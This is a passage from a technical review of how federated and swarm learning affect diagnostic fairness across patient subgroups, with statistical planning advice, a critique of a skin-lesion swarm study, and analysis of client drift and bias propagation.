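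Each model also needs its own threshold, chosen by a common rule, such as an overall false positive rate of 10% on validation data. Using the same threshold for every model isn't enough, because their scores may be on different scales. One of Tertulino and colleagues' models had an AUC of 0.820 but, at a threshold of 0.5, predicted death for 84% of patients, when only about 2% died. The researchers had added artificial positive cases at each site, which inflated the predicted risks.

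### How much of a gap is noise

Suppose a test set has 100 positive cases in each of two subgroups, and the true positive rate is 0.8 in both. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} \approx 0.057.$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 11 percentage points, so a measured gap of 10 points is compatible with no gap. Halving the margin takes 400 positive cases per subgroup, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A study that wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points needs about 1,000. These figures are for planning only. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that reliable confidence intervals can require anything from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the measure and other features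 of the study.

Comparing two training methods means estimating the difference between two gaps. If the models' errors were unrelated, the margin in this example would grow to about 0.16. In practice, both models tend to miss the same difficult cases, which makes the margin smaller. An evaluation can take advantage of this by resampling the test patients many times and calculating the difference between the two gaps on each resample. Checking whether two separate confidence intervals overlap ignores the shared errors.

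Studies that report a non-significant result should also report the smallest gap their data could reliably detect. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic patient data, the age gap averaged 0.113 and was not significant for any of 16 diseases, but the smallest detectable gap was about 0.33.

Comparing many subgroups also produces gaps by chance. If eight subgroups each had 100 positive cases and a true sensitivity of 0.8, the highest and lowest measured sensitivities would differ by about 11 percentage points on average. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common measures of disparity overstate it for this reason, especially when some groups are small, and that ordinary bootstrap intervals can fail to correct this.

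All these calculations treat the trained model as fixed. Retraining it with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the images, produces a different model and perhaps a different gap between groups. Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, trained the same chest X-ray classifier 50 times, changing only the seed. The overall AUC for any one finding varied by at most 0.023, but for one finding the difference in true positive rate between men and women varied by 0.226. Some of that variation may come from the thresholds, which the researchers set separately for each model. Still, someone who trains only one model with each method could find a large difference between the methods by chance.

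More recent work in other fields points the same way. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, the spread across six seeds for the worst-served group was 2.7 times as wide as the interval calculated from a single run. *MedFL-Stress*, another study of segmentation and site fairness, used five seeds. The 95% margin for the worst hospital's Dice score was 0.018 with FedAvg and 0.033 with FedBN, which keeps some image statistics local to each hospital. Naseer and colleagues used only 200 image slices per hospital in each round of this test, and they suspect that this made FedBN less stable. Some methods may therefore need more runs than others, but this result does not establish how much subgroup gaps vary in diagnosis.

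Five seeds are too few for some statistical tests. With five pairs, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common choice for paired runs, cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625. With ten pairs, the number Tertulino and colleagues used, the minimum is about 0.002.

### Intersections and hidden subgroups

A model can look fair when patients are grouped by sex or by age alone, yet perform worse for particular combinations of the two. Suppose it finds 90% of disease in younger women and older men but 70% in older women and younger men. If the four groups have equal numbers of sick patients, it finds 80% in each sex and each age group, so neither comparison shows a gap.

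Small numbers make such failures hard to confirm. *Fairness Beyond Demographics* (Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) splits HAM10000, a public collection of skin lesion images, into eight groups by sex and age. Its test set of about 1,000 images has an average of 125 per group, and only some of those show cancer. In Roy and colleagues' data, the largest gap, 0.703, was for combinations of race and insurance, but the smallest such group had an average of three positive cases. By their formula, the smallest detectable gap was 1.02, which is larger than the maximum possible gap. Researchers should choose the intersections they will test in advance, set a minimum number of positive cases, and report smaller groups as unresolved, because silently dropping them would hide the patients about whom least is known.

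Some subgroups have no label in the records. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for them in 223,228 chest X-rays, using a classifier for enlarged hearts. They combined its predictions with image features from a separate general-purpose model and sorted the X-rays into 15 clusters. To avoid finding patterns in noise, they formed the clusters on validation data and measured performance on separate test data. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the clusters, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded information such as sex, race and type of X-ray. The clusters matched the way the X-ray was taken more closely than patient demographics.

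The range is wider partly because the clustering used the classifier's own predictions, which could group likely errors together. One cluster consisted almost entirely of X-rays that the classifier had predicted to be positive, so its true and false positive rates were both 0.98. Clusters formed this way would also differ between trained models, which makes them unsuitable for comparing training methods. It would be better to form the clusters once, from the image features alone, and use them for every model.

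Masroor and colleagues clustered HAM10000 on image features alone, and the seven resulting clusters matched sex and age only weakly. However, the share of malignant lesions ranged from zero to 66%, and neither the true positive rate nor AUC can be computed for a cluster with no malignant lesions. Clusters can reveal failures that don't show up when patients are grouped by demographics, but they can't replace demographic groups in a study of fairness between men and women or between young and old.

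### Checklist

- Publish a table of sick and healthy patients by site and subgroup. Each site should have more than one subgroup.
- Train collaborative, site-only, centralised and per-subgroup models, plus a control with matched data volume.
- Give every method a similar tuning budget and the same stopping rule, and check each subgroup's training curve.
- Keep each patient's images together, and use the same test patients for every model.
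- Fix the threshold rule, the intersections and the minimum number of positive cases before looking at the test results.
- Run each method with at least ten seeds, and report the variation between runs as well as the uncertainty from the test set.
- Put a confidence interval on the difference between the methods' gaps.

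## A worked example: swarm learning on skin lesion images

Fan and colleagues were the first to compare subgroup gaps under swarm learning, centralised training and training at a single site. They concluded in 2021 that swarm learning does not make a model less fair than centralised training does, but their results are less favourable than this suggests. The swarm model had smaller gaps in recall (the true positive rate) between men and women and between age groups than the centralised model had. However, its recall was lower in every group, and the groups with higher recall under centralised training lost the most.

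### Four simulated hospitals

The images come from ISIC 2018, a public set of 10,015 pictures from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin. Each picture shows one of seven types of lesion, and two thirds of them show ordinary moles (nevi):

| Lesion type | Images | 20% for testing | Augmentation factor as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 6,705 | 1,341 | none |
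| Melanoma | 1,113 | 223 | 50 |
| Benign keratosis | 1,099 | 220 | 40 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 514 | 103 | 10 |
| Actinic keratosis | 327 | 65 | 15 |
| Vascular lesion | 142 | 28 | 5 |
| Dermatofibroma | 115 | 23 | 5 |

Fan and colleagues set aside a random 20% of the images for testing, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of patients above and below 60. The test counts in the table are estimates, calculated as 20% of the images of each type. They divided the remaining images among four simulated hospitals, one for each combination of sex and age group.

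To make up for the shortage of rare lesions, the researchers added altered copies of the training images, a step called augmentation. The printed multiplication factors are probably a misprint, because they would give melanoma about 44,500 training images and dermatofibroma 460. If the same factors were instead 50 for dermatofibroma, 40 for vascular lesions, and 5 each for melanoma and benign keratosis, every type would have between 3,900 and 5,400 images. Either way, copies don't add patients, and the four hospitals had only about 92 original dermatofibroma images between them.

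All the models used VGG19, a standard image network with 19 layers. The centralised model trained on the pooled data, and the swarm model trained on the same data spread over the four hospitals. The third model, which the paper calls "single", trained only on the men under 60, so it was both a site-only and a subgroup-only model. No model trained on data from just one of the other three hospitals.

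The paper does not give the swarm's merging interval, the site weights or the training length for any model. Some of the difference between the swarm and centralised models could therefore come from under-training.

### Recall, precision and F1

The table gives the published results. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it falls when either of them is low.

| Measure | Test patients | Centralised | Swarm | Trained on men under 60 |
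|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Men | 0.680 | 0.658 | 0.460 |
| Recall | Women | 0.893 | 0.731 | 0.547 |
| Recall | 60 and over | 0.752 | 0.698 | 0.428 |
| Recall | Under 60 | 0.900 | 0.762 | 0.723 |
| Precision | Men | 0.774 | 0.691 | 0.579 |
| Precision | Women | 0.899 | 0.758 | 0.786 |
| Precision | 60 and over | 0.812 | 0.760 | 0.578 |
| Precision | Under 60 | 0.839 | 0.638 | 0.761 |
| F1 | Men | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.498 |
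| F1 | Women | 0.892 | 0.737 | 0.617 |
| F1 | 60 and over | 0.776 | 0.712 | 0.471 |
| F1 | Under 60 | 0.834 | 0.660 | 0.716 |

These are averages over the seven lesion types, and each type almost certainly counts equally. The printed formula for EOD averages over types in this way, and the recall figures are consistent with it. If recall were simply the share of lesions that the model classified correctly, splitting the same patients by sex or by age would give the same overall figure. But with half the patients in each group, the centralised model would have an overall recall of 0.787 by one split and 0.826 by the other.

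Each lesion type counts equally in the averages, so rare types have a large influence. Dermatofibromas and vascular lesions together make up 2.6% of the images but two sevenths of every average.

### Two names for one formula

Fan and colleagues report two fairness scores, SPD and EOD. In their notation $z=0$ is the better-served group, $z=1$ is the other group, and $C$ is the number of lesion types. Written out, their formulas are

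$$\mathrm{SPD} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left[P(\hat{y}=y \mid y=c, z=0) - P(\hat{y}=y \mid y=c, z=1)\right],$$

$$\mathrm{EOD} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left[\mathrm{TPR}^{c}_{z=0} - \mathrm{TPR}^{c}_{z=1}\right].$$

But they define $\mathrm{TPR}^{c}_{z}$ as $P(\hat{y}=y \mid y=c, z)$, which makes the two formulas identical. Both measure the average gap in recall, so if the researchers had used them as printed, every SPD value would equal the EOD value next to it.

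The published values differ, and subtraction shows where they come from. Every result below matches the published score to three decimal places:

| Published score | Centralised | Swarm | Trained on men under 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOD, sex (recall gap) | 0.893 − 0.680 = 0.213 | 0.731 − 0.658 = 0.073 | 0.547 − 0.460 = 0.087 |
| EOD, age (recall gap) | 0.900 − 0.752 = 0.148 | 0.762 − 0.698 = 0.064 | 0.723 − 0.428 = 0.295 |
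| "SPD", sex (precision gap) | 0.899 − 0.774 = 0.125 | 0.758 − 0.691 = 0.067 | 0.786 − 0.579 = 0.207 |
| "SPD", age (precision gap) | 0.839 − 0.812 = 0.027 | 0.760 − 0.638 = 0.122 | 0.761 − 0.578 = 0.183 |

The EOD values are correctly labelled, but the "SPD" values are actually gaps in precision, so the study contains no evidence about statistical parity. The published averages are not enough to calculate the true SPD.

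The swarm model's age gap in precision also runs in the opposite direction from the others. The centralised model was slightly more precise for patients under 60 than for older patients, while the swarm model was much less precise for the younger group. The published figure of 0.122 does not show this reversal.

### Smaller gaps through lower recall

Swarm learning cut the recall gap between the sexes from 0.213 with the centralised model to 0.073, but only because recall fell more for women than for men. It fell from 0.893 to 0.731 for women and from 0.680 to 0.658 for men. Among 100 men and 100 women whose lesions were spread evenly over the seven types, the centralised model would name the right type for about 68 men and 89 women, and the swarm model for about 66 men and 73 women.

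Age follows the same pattern. The recall gap shrank from 0.148 to 0.064 because recall fell more for younger patients (from 0.900 to 0.762) than for older ones (from 0.752 to 0.698). Precision and F1 also fell in all four groups. The gaps narrowed through levelling down, with small losses even for the groups that were already worse off.

Fan and colleagues recognise the problem when they discuss the model trained on younger men. Its recall gap between the sexes (0.087) was smaller than the centralised model's, which they attribute to its poor recall for both men and women. The same explanation fits the swarm model's gap of 0.073, but they count that figure in favour of swarm learning. They also list as a highlight that swarm learning does not degrade performance or fairness relative to centralised training. The performance claim contradicts their own table and their statement elsewhere in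 the paper that centralised training achieved the best results.

The swarm model did better than the centralised one on three of the four published fairness scores. The exception is the age gap in precision, which was 0.122 for the swarm model and 0.027 for the centralised one.

### Compared with training on younger men alone

Swarm learning looks much better when compared with the model trained on men under 60. Recall was higher by 0.198 for men, 0.184 for women, 0.270 for patients of 60 and over, and 0.039 for those under 60. All four published fairness scores were also better. Here the recall gap between age groups narrowed from 0.295 to 0.064 because recall improved more for the older patients, who had been worse served.

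Younger patients, however, did not clearly benefit. Their recall rose slightly, meaning that the swarm model recognised slightly more of their lesions, averaged over the lesion types. But its diagnoses for them were less reliable, with precision falling from 0.761 to 0.638. This fall outweighed the rise in recall and lowered F1 from 0.716 to 0.660. Precision also fell slightly for women, from 0.786 to 0.758, although their F1 rose.

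A hospital deciding whether to join a swarm would want to know how joining would affect the model's results for its own patients. The study doesn't show this even for the one hospital that had its own model. It reports results for all men and for everyone under 60, but not for that hospital's patients, who were men under 60. F1 fell among younger patients, which is a reason to suspect that this hospital gained little, but the fall could equally have been among the younger women.

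The comparison also has no control matched for the number of images, so it can't separate the benefit of more images from the benefit of more varied patients. Because the researchers tested their one subgroup-only model on everybody, the study provides no evidence about per-subgroup models.

All three models had higher recall for women than for men, even the one trained only on men. A shortage of men in the training data can't explain the gap in that model. The men's lesions may have been harder to classify, or the gap may be due to chance.

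### How much could be chance

Fan and colleagues report one value per cell, with no confidence intervals and no repeated runs. By contrast, Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues ran between 5 and 100 permutations of each scenario and estimated intervals by bootstrapping.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the uncertainty. Suppose that men and women each supplied half of the test images of every type, and that a group's recall $r$ was the same for all types. The variance of the group's average recall is then

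$$\frac{r(1-r)}{C^2}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c},$$

where $n_c$ is the group's number of test images of type $c$. With about 12 dermatofibromas and 14 vascular lesions per sex, these two types account for roughly 70% of the variance. One more or one fewer correct dermatofibroma changes a group's average recall by about 0.012.

The 95% margins come out as follows. For the change in the gap, the calculation treats the two models' errors as unrelated:

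| Quantity | Estimate | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sex gap in recall, centralised | 0.213 | ± 0.07 |
| Sex gap in recall, swarm | 0.073 | ± 0.09 |
| Narrowing of the sex gap | 0.140 | ± 0.11 |
| Narrowing of the age gap | 0.084 | ± 0.11 |

So the centralised model's sex gap is probably real, at least for that one trained model, while the swarm model's could be zero. The choice of test images probably doesn't explain all of the narrowing by sex, but it might explain the narrowing by age. The true margins of error for these changes would be smaller because both models were tested on the same images, but larger if a rare lesion was concentrated in one group.

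None of this accounts for the variation from retraining. In Forde and colleagues' chest X-ray classifiers, changing the random seed moved one sex gap by more than the sex gap changed here, though the tasks are different.

The same patients may also appear in both the training and test sets, because Fan and colleagues split their images at random and mention no check for repeat patients. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) lost nearly half of 69,982 images selected from the ISIC archive when they excluded multiple images of the same patient. Any overlap between training and test patients would have helped the younger men's model mainly on patients under 60.

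The averages also treat all mistakes alike. Mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole could be fatal, while confusing two benign lesions may not matter much. Without results for each lesion type, readers cannot tell whether the swarm model missed more cancers in women than the centralised model did, or mainly confused benign lesions.

The study therefore gives reasonable but preliminary support to the narrow claim that a swarm of four very different hospitals produced a model with higher recall, across the patient population, than a model trained at one of them. It doesn't support choosing swarm over centralised training for fairness when the data can be pooled. In their closing discussion, Fan and colleagues say that they can't conclude that swarm learning offers the best balance of performance and fairness for other clinical tasks, and that the swarm model is still biased. They also warn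 that the blockchain network is complicated to set up, and leave the question of how swarm learning affects fairness to future work.

### Later studies

There appears to be no direct replication. In the closest study, *Demystifying Swarm Learning*, Han, Ma and Han (2022) divided chest X-rays among three sites. In one experiment each site held a different age band, and in another the share of women at the three sites was 90%, 50% and 10%. They conclude that swarm learning is fairer than centralised training, but their fairness experiments compared it only with models trained at a single site.

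They also use "fairness" to mean that the models at different sites perform similarly on the same test images. Swarm learning largely guarantees this, because the sites receive the same merged model at every synchronisation. Fairness in this sense is a poor measure of performance gaps between patient groups. In the age experiment, for example, the swarm models had an AUC of about 0.71 on the site with patients up to 30 and about 0.74 on the two sites with older patients.

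In the sex experiment, swarm learning raised AUC on every test set. The AUC gap between the mostly female and mostly male test sets was 0.002, 0.013 and 0.010 for the three site-only models, and 0.015, 0.008 and 0.013 for the swarm models at the same sites. These gaps are all small, and Han and colleagues give no intervals for them, but there is no sign that swarm learning narrowed them.

Mantovani and colleagues also measured fairness in swarm learning, in October 2026, but they compared sites rather than patient groups. They used intensive care records instead of images and deliberately gave all the sites a similar mix of data. Their measure, Jain's index, equals 1 when every site has the same performance. It is not very sensitive, since two sites with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.70 would have an index of 0.985.

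Newer work on skin lesions by Raumanns and colleagues tests how the mix of training patients affects the gaps between groups, though without a swarm model. They trained classifiers to separate malignant from benign lesions, using seven mixes from all men to all women and five random seeds for each. They kept the training sets the same size and tested on equal numbers of men and women. Their standard model did better on men when men made up at least 75% of the training data, and about equally well on both sexes when the mix was even. However, patients aged 50 and under had the highest AUC whatever the mix, even when they supplied only 5% of the training images. The researchers ran no significance tests, but the pattern suggests that bringing in patients from other hospitals could reduce a sex gap more easily than an age gap.

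Even the direction of the sex gap is uncertain. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, used smartphone photographs of 1,179 lesions from Brazil. Their neural network did better on men (average AUC 0.758, against 0.716 for women), and changing the sex mix of the training data had no significant effect. They also cite a model for the ISIC 2017 images with an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.77 for women, and two studies that found no significant difference. Fan and colleagues, however, found better results for women with all three of their models. Repeating their experiment on a single set of images would therefore not settle how swarm learning affects the sex gap.

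## Why averaging models can widen or narrow a gap

Fan and colleagues' swarm model had smaller recall gaps than their centralised model. Chance or under-training may explain the difference, but local training followed by averaging can also widen or narrow a subgroup gap.

### Keeping the data apart changes nothing by itself

Write $F_k(w)$ for the average loss at site $k$ and $f(w)$ for the average loss over all $n$ images. Since site $k$ holds $n_k$ of them,

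$$f(w) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w).$$

The simplest form of centralised training computes the gradient $\nabla f$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. With current parameters $w_t$ and learning rate $\eta$, the new parameters are $w_t - \eta \nabla f(w_t)$.

Now let each site take one such step on all its own images, which gives $w^k = w_t - \eta \nabla F_k(w_t)$. The server then averages the results by data size:

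$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w^k = w_t \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \nabla F_k(w_t) = w_t - \eta \nabla f(w_t).$$

The weights add up to one, and the weighted gradients add up to the gradient on the pooled data. The collaborative model is therefore identical to the centralised one after every round, with the same subgroup gaps. McMahan and colleagues start from this equivalence and obtain FedAvg by repeating the local step several times before averaging. The equivalence also requires weights proportional to data size. With the unweighted average common in swarm learning, a single step matches centralised training on data reweighted so that every hospital counts equally.

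Saciuk, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance and validity of federated versus centralized analyses in treatment-resistant depression*, tested this kind of equivalence on patient records instead of images. They used logistic regression to predict which of 7,272 Israeli adults on antidepressants would need a third line of treatment within two years. They divided the records into two sites, Greater Tel Aviv and the rest of the country. At each step, the sites sent only the first and second derivatives of their losses to a coordinator, which combined them. The sites did no local training that could make the federated model differ from the centralised one. Both models had an AUC of 64.6%, and the coefficients they had in common differed by less than 0.01 on average.

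The gaps between subgroups did not match, however. The table shows how many more cases per 100 each model missed in a subgroup than in its reference group:

| Subgroup | Reference group | Centralised | Federated | Federated, with all variables chosen by either site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab patients | General population | 11.2 | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Orthodox Jewish patients | General population | 2.4 | −1.7 | 3.9 |
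| Low socioeconomic status | Middle | 13.3 | −0.9 | 16.4 |
| High socioeconomic status | Middle | 3.8 | 1.0 | 3.6 |

The most likely reason is the choice of variables. The centralised and federated procedures each selected 24 of 57 candidate variables, 23 of them the same. The remaining variable was socioeconomic status in the centralised model and age at first episode in the federated one. In the centralised model, low socioeconomic status cut the estimated odds of treatment resistance by about a fifth, which would push some poorer patients below the threshold and cause the model to miss more of their cases. Another federated model, shown in the last column, did include socioeconomic status, and its gaps were close to those of the centralised model.

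This explanation is incomplete, and Saciuk and colleagues do not offer one of their own. A model trained only on Tel Aviv patients also did not include socioeconomic status, yet it missed 8.8 more cases per 100 among its poorer patients. Some subgroups were small, and the gaps have no confidence intervals. The study supports the equivalence for fitting a given model. It also shows that two models with the same AUC and nearly the same coefficients can have quite different gaps, so it gives no reason to think that federation itself made the model fairer.

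### How local steps shift the model

When each site takes several local steps per round, its copy of the model moves towards the parameters that suit its own patients. Researchers call this client drift, and averaging does not fully undo it. According to earlier theory summarised in *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025), FedAvg on dissimilar sites settles at a point other than the centralised solution. Extra rounds will not remove that difference, although they would if the model were merely under-trained.

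An invented model with a single parameter $\theta$ shows what this can do to a gap. Two sites of equal size each hold one patient group, and the loss at site $i$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} a_i (\theta - c_i)^2, \qquad a = (1, 9), \quad c = (0, 1).$$

Here $c_i$ is the best value of $\theta$ for patients at site $i$, and $a_i$ sets how steeply the loss rises away from it. Centralised training minimises the average loss by solving $a_1(\theta - c_1) + a_2(\theta - c_2) = 0$. The solution is $\theta = 0.9$, close to the second site's best value because the loss rises more steeply there. The losses are 0.405 at the first site and 0.045 at the second.

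If each site instead trains its own model to the end, the two models are 0 and 1, and their average is 0.5. The losses become 0.125 and 1.125. The average depends on each site's best value but not on how steeply the loss rises around it.

FedAvg falls between these extremes. After $K$ local steps, site $i$ has covered a share $s_i = 1 - (1 - \eta a_i)^K$ of the distance to its own best value. The model stops changing from round to round when the two sites' moves cancel, at $\theta = s_2/(s_1 + s_2)$. With a learning rate of 0.1:

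| Local steps per round | $\theta$ | Loss, first site | Loss, second site | First minus second | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as centralised) | 0.900 | 0.405 | 0.045 | 0.360 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.839 | 0.352 | 0.117 | 0.235 | 0.469 |
| 4 | 0.744 | 0.277 | 0.295 | −0.018 | 0.572 |
| 10 | 0.606 | 0.183 | 0.700 | −0.517 | 0.883 |
| Until fully trained | 0.500 | 0.125 | 1.125 | −1.000 | 1.250 |

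For the same patients, four local steps almost close the gap, while ten open a larger one in the opposite direction. The total loss rises with every extra local step, whether the gap narrows or widens.

Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, analyses this shift for any number of sites and parameters with quadratic losses like these. The shift is zero with one local step, and its worst case is proportional to how strongly the sites disagree at the centralised solution. The 0.4 in this example is the largest shift possible for the same disagreement and range of steepness. For a fixed number of local steps, the shift disappears as the learning rate approaches zero. The error bound in *Exact and Linear Convergence for Federated Learning under Arbitrary Client Participation* (2025) behaves similarly, with a drift term that grows with the square of the learning rate and the square of the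 number of local steps beyond the first.

The shift occurs only if the sites differ in steepness as well as in their best values. If both sites had the same steepness, each would cover the same share of the distance to its own best value, and FedAvg would settle at the centralised solution. Patel (2025), in *What Makes Local Updates Effective*, likewise identifies similar curvature across sites as the condition under which local steps can outperform centralised methods. Hospitals can't easily check this condition in advance, and neural network losses are not quadratic. The example shows that averaging can widen or narrow a gap, but not by how much in practice.

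A large hospital's size can also count twice. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026) point out in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* that FedAvg gives a larger site more weight in the average, and that the site also takes more local steps because each pass through its data contains more batches. If every local step in the four-hospital example moves a copy about equally far, each hospital's influence is proportional to the square of its size. Hospital A's share then rises from 40% to 53%, and the share of older men, who are scarce at A, falls from 20% to about 17%.

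### When one group is harder to diagnose

Suppose now that the first site's images are harder to read, which adds 1.0 to its loss whatever the value of $\theta$. Neither solution moves, because a constant does not affect the gradient. The gap changes a great deal:

| Model | Loss, first site | Loss, second site | Gap | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 1.405 | 0.045 | 1.36 | 1.45 |
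| Average of fully trained local models | 1.125 | 1.125 | 0 | 2.25 |

The first site gains 0.28 from averaging, so this is not pure levelling down, but the second site loses 1.08. Averaging now looks perfect only if we judge it by the gap alone.

Erraji and colleagues show why equal losses are a poor target when sites differ in difficulty. If a model has the same loss at every site, that loss can't be lower than the lowest achievable at the hardest site. In this example, equal losses would mean a loss of at least 1.0 at the second site, where zero was possible. They propose comparing each site's loss with the lowest achievable on its own data. By that standard, the averaged model treats the sites very unequally, exceeding the minimum by 0.125 at the first site and by 1.125 at the second. Their work concerns sites, but the same arithmetic applies to patient groups.

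### Gaps across 51 census sites

*Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* (Chang and Shokri, 2023) reports the fullest test of whether federated learning itself adds to subgroup gaps. Most of the data came from the US census, divided into 51 sites (the 50 states and Puerto Rico), each with 1,000 people for training and 2,000 for testing. Small neural networks predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, had public health insurance or was employed. A separate task was to predict age group from CelebA, a set of 200,000 celebrity photographs, which the researchers divided among sites at random.

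They compared site-only, centralised and FedAvg models over five runs. The table gives the equalised odds difference, measured on each site's own test data and averaged over the sites:

| Task and attribute | Site-only | Centralised | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Income, sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Health insurance, race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Health insurance, sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
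| Employment, race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Employment, sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| CelebA age, sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

FedAvg was more accurate than the site-only models in every task, by 2.6 to 6.4 percentage points. Its gaps were wider than the centralised model's for income and CelebA, but equal or slightly narrower for health insurance and employment. The pattern was much the same for SPD. In their abstract, Chang and Shokri describe bias as higher under federated learning than under centralised training, and do not mention the tasks where it was not.

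Even for income, the evidence is mixed. The race gap was wider under FedAvg than under centralised training by more than the variation between runs would suggest. The sex gap was 0.198 under FedAvg and 0.177 under centralised training, a difference smaller than the centralised figure's standard deviation of 0.030. The sex gap had been 0.146 before sites joined the federation, but pooling the data would also have raised it to 0.177.

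Drift could explain the difference between the census tasks, because the states had quite different mixes of people in the income data and similar mixes in the other two tasks. It does not explain CelebA, where the gap widened although a random split gives every site nearly the same mix. The results for other algorithms do not fit either. FedProx, which penalises local models for moving far from the shared one, and Mime, which corrects the direction of local steps, left the income gaps about the same as FedAvg did. FedNova, which corrects for unequal numbers of local steps, also made no difference, but every state had 1,000 training examples, so it had nothing to correct. SCAFFOLD, another drift correction, halved the sex gap to 0.099, but its accuracy of 0.695 was below even the site-only models' 0.738.

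Training settings are another possible explanation. In the two tasks where FedAvg did as well as centralised training, health insurance and employment, the centralised models used a learning rate of 0.001, while every other model used 0.1. A centralised model also received about 1,600 successive updates in one pass through the pooled census data, compared with 32 for each FedAvg copy. Overall accuracy in the income task was nearly equal (0.787 and 0.785), which is evidence against severe under-training but does not rule it out for small racial groups.

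Evidence from other fields does not show whether averaging widens or narrows the gap. In *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (2026), which compared users of different classes of device, the centralised model was the most accurate, but its fairness was 6.87% worse than the FedAvg baseline's. In *Mitigating Group-Level Fairness Disparities in Federated Visual Language Models* (2025), the gap in a smile-detection task widened slightly, from 0.130 to 0.148, when the number of sites rose from 5 to 40, but the training method was one designed for fairness, not plain FedAvg. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) examined 50 federated models of similar accuracy and found that their statistical parity gaps varied, by different amounts at different sites. A difference in fairness between one federated and one centralised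 model may therefore have little to do with averaging.

### Does bias spread from site to site?

Chang and Shokri also found that individual states with a wide gap in their own site-only model tended to get a fairer model from the federation, while those with a narrow gap tended to get a less fair one. The correlation was strong ($p < 0.0001$), and they attribute it to bias spreading from a few sites to the rest.

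The correlation is weak evidence for this, because much of it follows from how benefit is defined. A state's benefit is its own model's gap minus the federated model's gap. If the federated gap were 0.20 everywhere, a state that started at 0.30 would gain 0.10 and one that started at 0.10 would lose 0.10, whatever had caused the common gap. Measurement error strengthens the correlation, because a state whose own gap is overestimated will appear to benefit more.

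Chang and Shokri also tested the spread of bias more directly. In each round, they recalculated the average without one site's update and measured how the gaps at the other sites changed, then added up the changes over all the rounds. Updates from the states with the widest gaps tended to widen the gaps elsewhere, and those from the states with the narrowest gaps tended to narrow them. For the least biased state, local training narrowed the gap and averaging then widened it again. These results support the idea that averaging transfers bias between sites. They don't show how the other states would have fared if a biased state had never joined, because that would require retraining without it, not just leaving it out of one average at a time. *Fairis* (2026), which proposes giving less weight to sites with wider gaps, leaves open what share of a federation's sites must be fair before joining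 improves fairness.

Finally, Chang and Shokri traced the income model's sex gap to a small part of the network. Sex was one of the inputs, and 104 of the 1,792 parameters they examined acted directly on it. Local training in the most biased states made these parameters larger, and averaging passed the increase on to everyone. After training, the researchers rescaled only these parameters:

| Scaling of the 104 parameters | Equalised odds difference | Accuracy |
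|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.779 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.198 | 0.785 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

Rescaling other parameters in the first layer had little effect on the gap, which is good evidence that the model's direct use of sex caused most of it. The implications for medical images are less clear, because the patient's sex is not an explicit input. A network can often infer sex from an X-ray, as Jones and Glocker's classifiers did, but the relevant parameters may be spread through many layers and also help with diagnosis. Chang and Shokri leave models without an explicit group input to future work.

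### Skin images from four centres

Chang and Shokri repeated the comparison on ISIC 2019, a set of skin lesion images in which the task was to choose among nine diagnoses. They used the four medical centres with more than 1,900 images and took 1,500 from each for training and 400 for validation. All the models were EfficientNets, a standard family of image networks. The gap is the difference in accuracy between men and women, averaged over four runs:

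| Centre | Accuracy: site-only | Centralised | FedAvg | Gap: site-only | Centralised | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.658 | 0.672 | 0.546 | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 0.972 | 0.973 | 0.908 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.770 | 0.782 | 0.702 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.130 |
| 4 | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.536 | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.066 |

FedAvg had the widest gap at every centre. Its gap averaged 0.075, compared with 0.040 for the centralised model and 0.029 for the site-only models.

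But FedAvg also had the lowest accuracy at every centre, between 6 and 18 points below the centre's own model. Its accuracy varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of 0.108 to 0.118. Chang and Shokri suggest that differences between the centres made training unstable and slow to converge. A partly trained network may do well on the most common diagnoses and badly on the rest, and if men and women have different diagnoses, their accuracy will differ. In that case, more rounds or a better learning rate might have removed the extra gap. The experiment can't show whether the extra gap came from incomplete training or from a lasting shift like the one in the two-site example.

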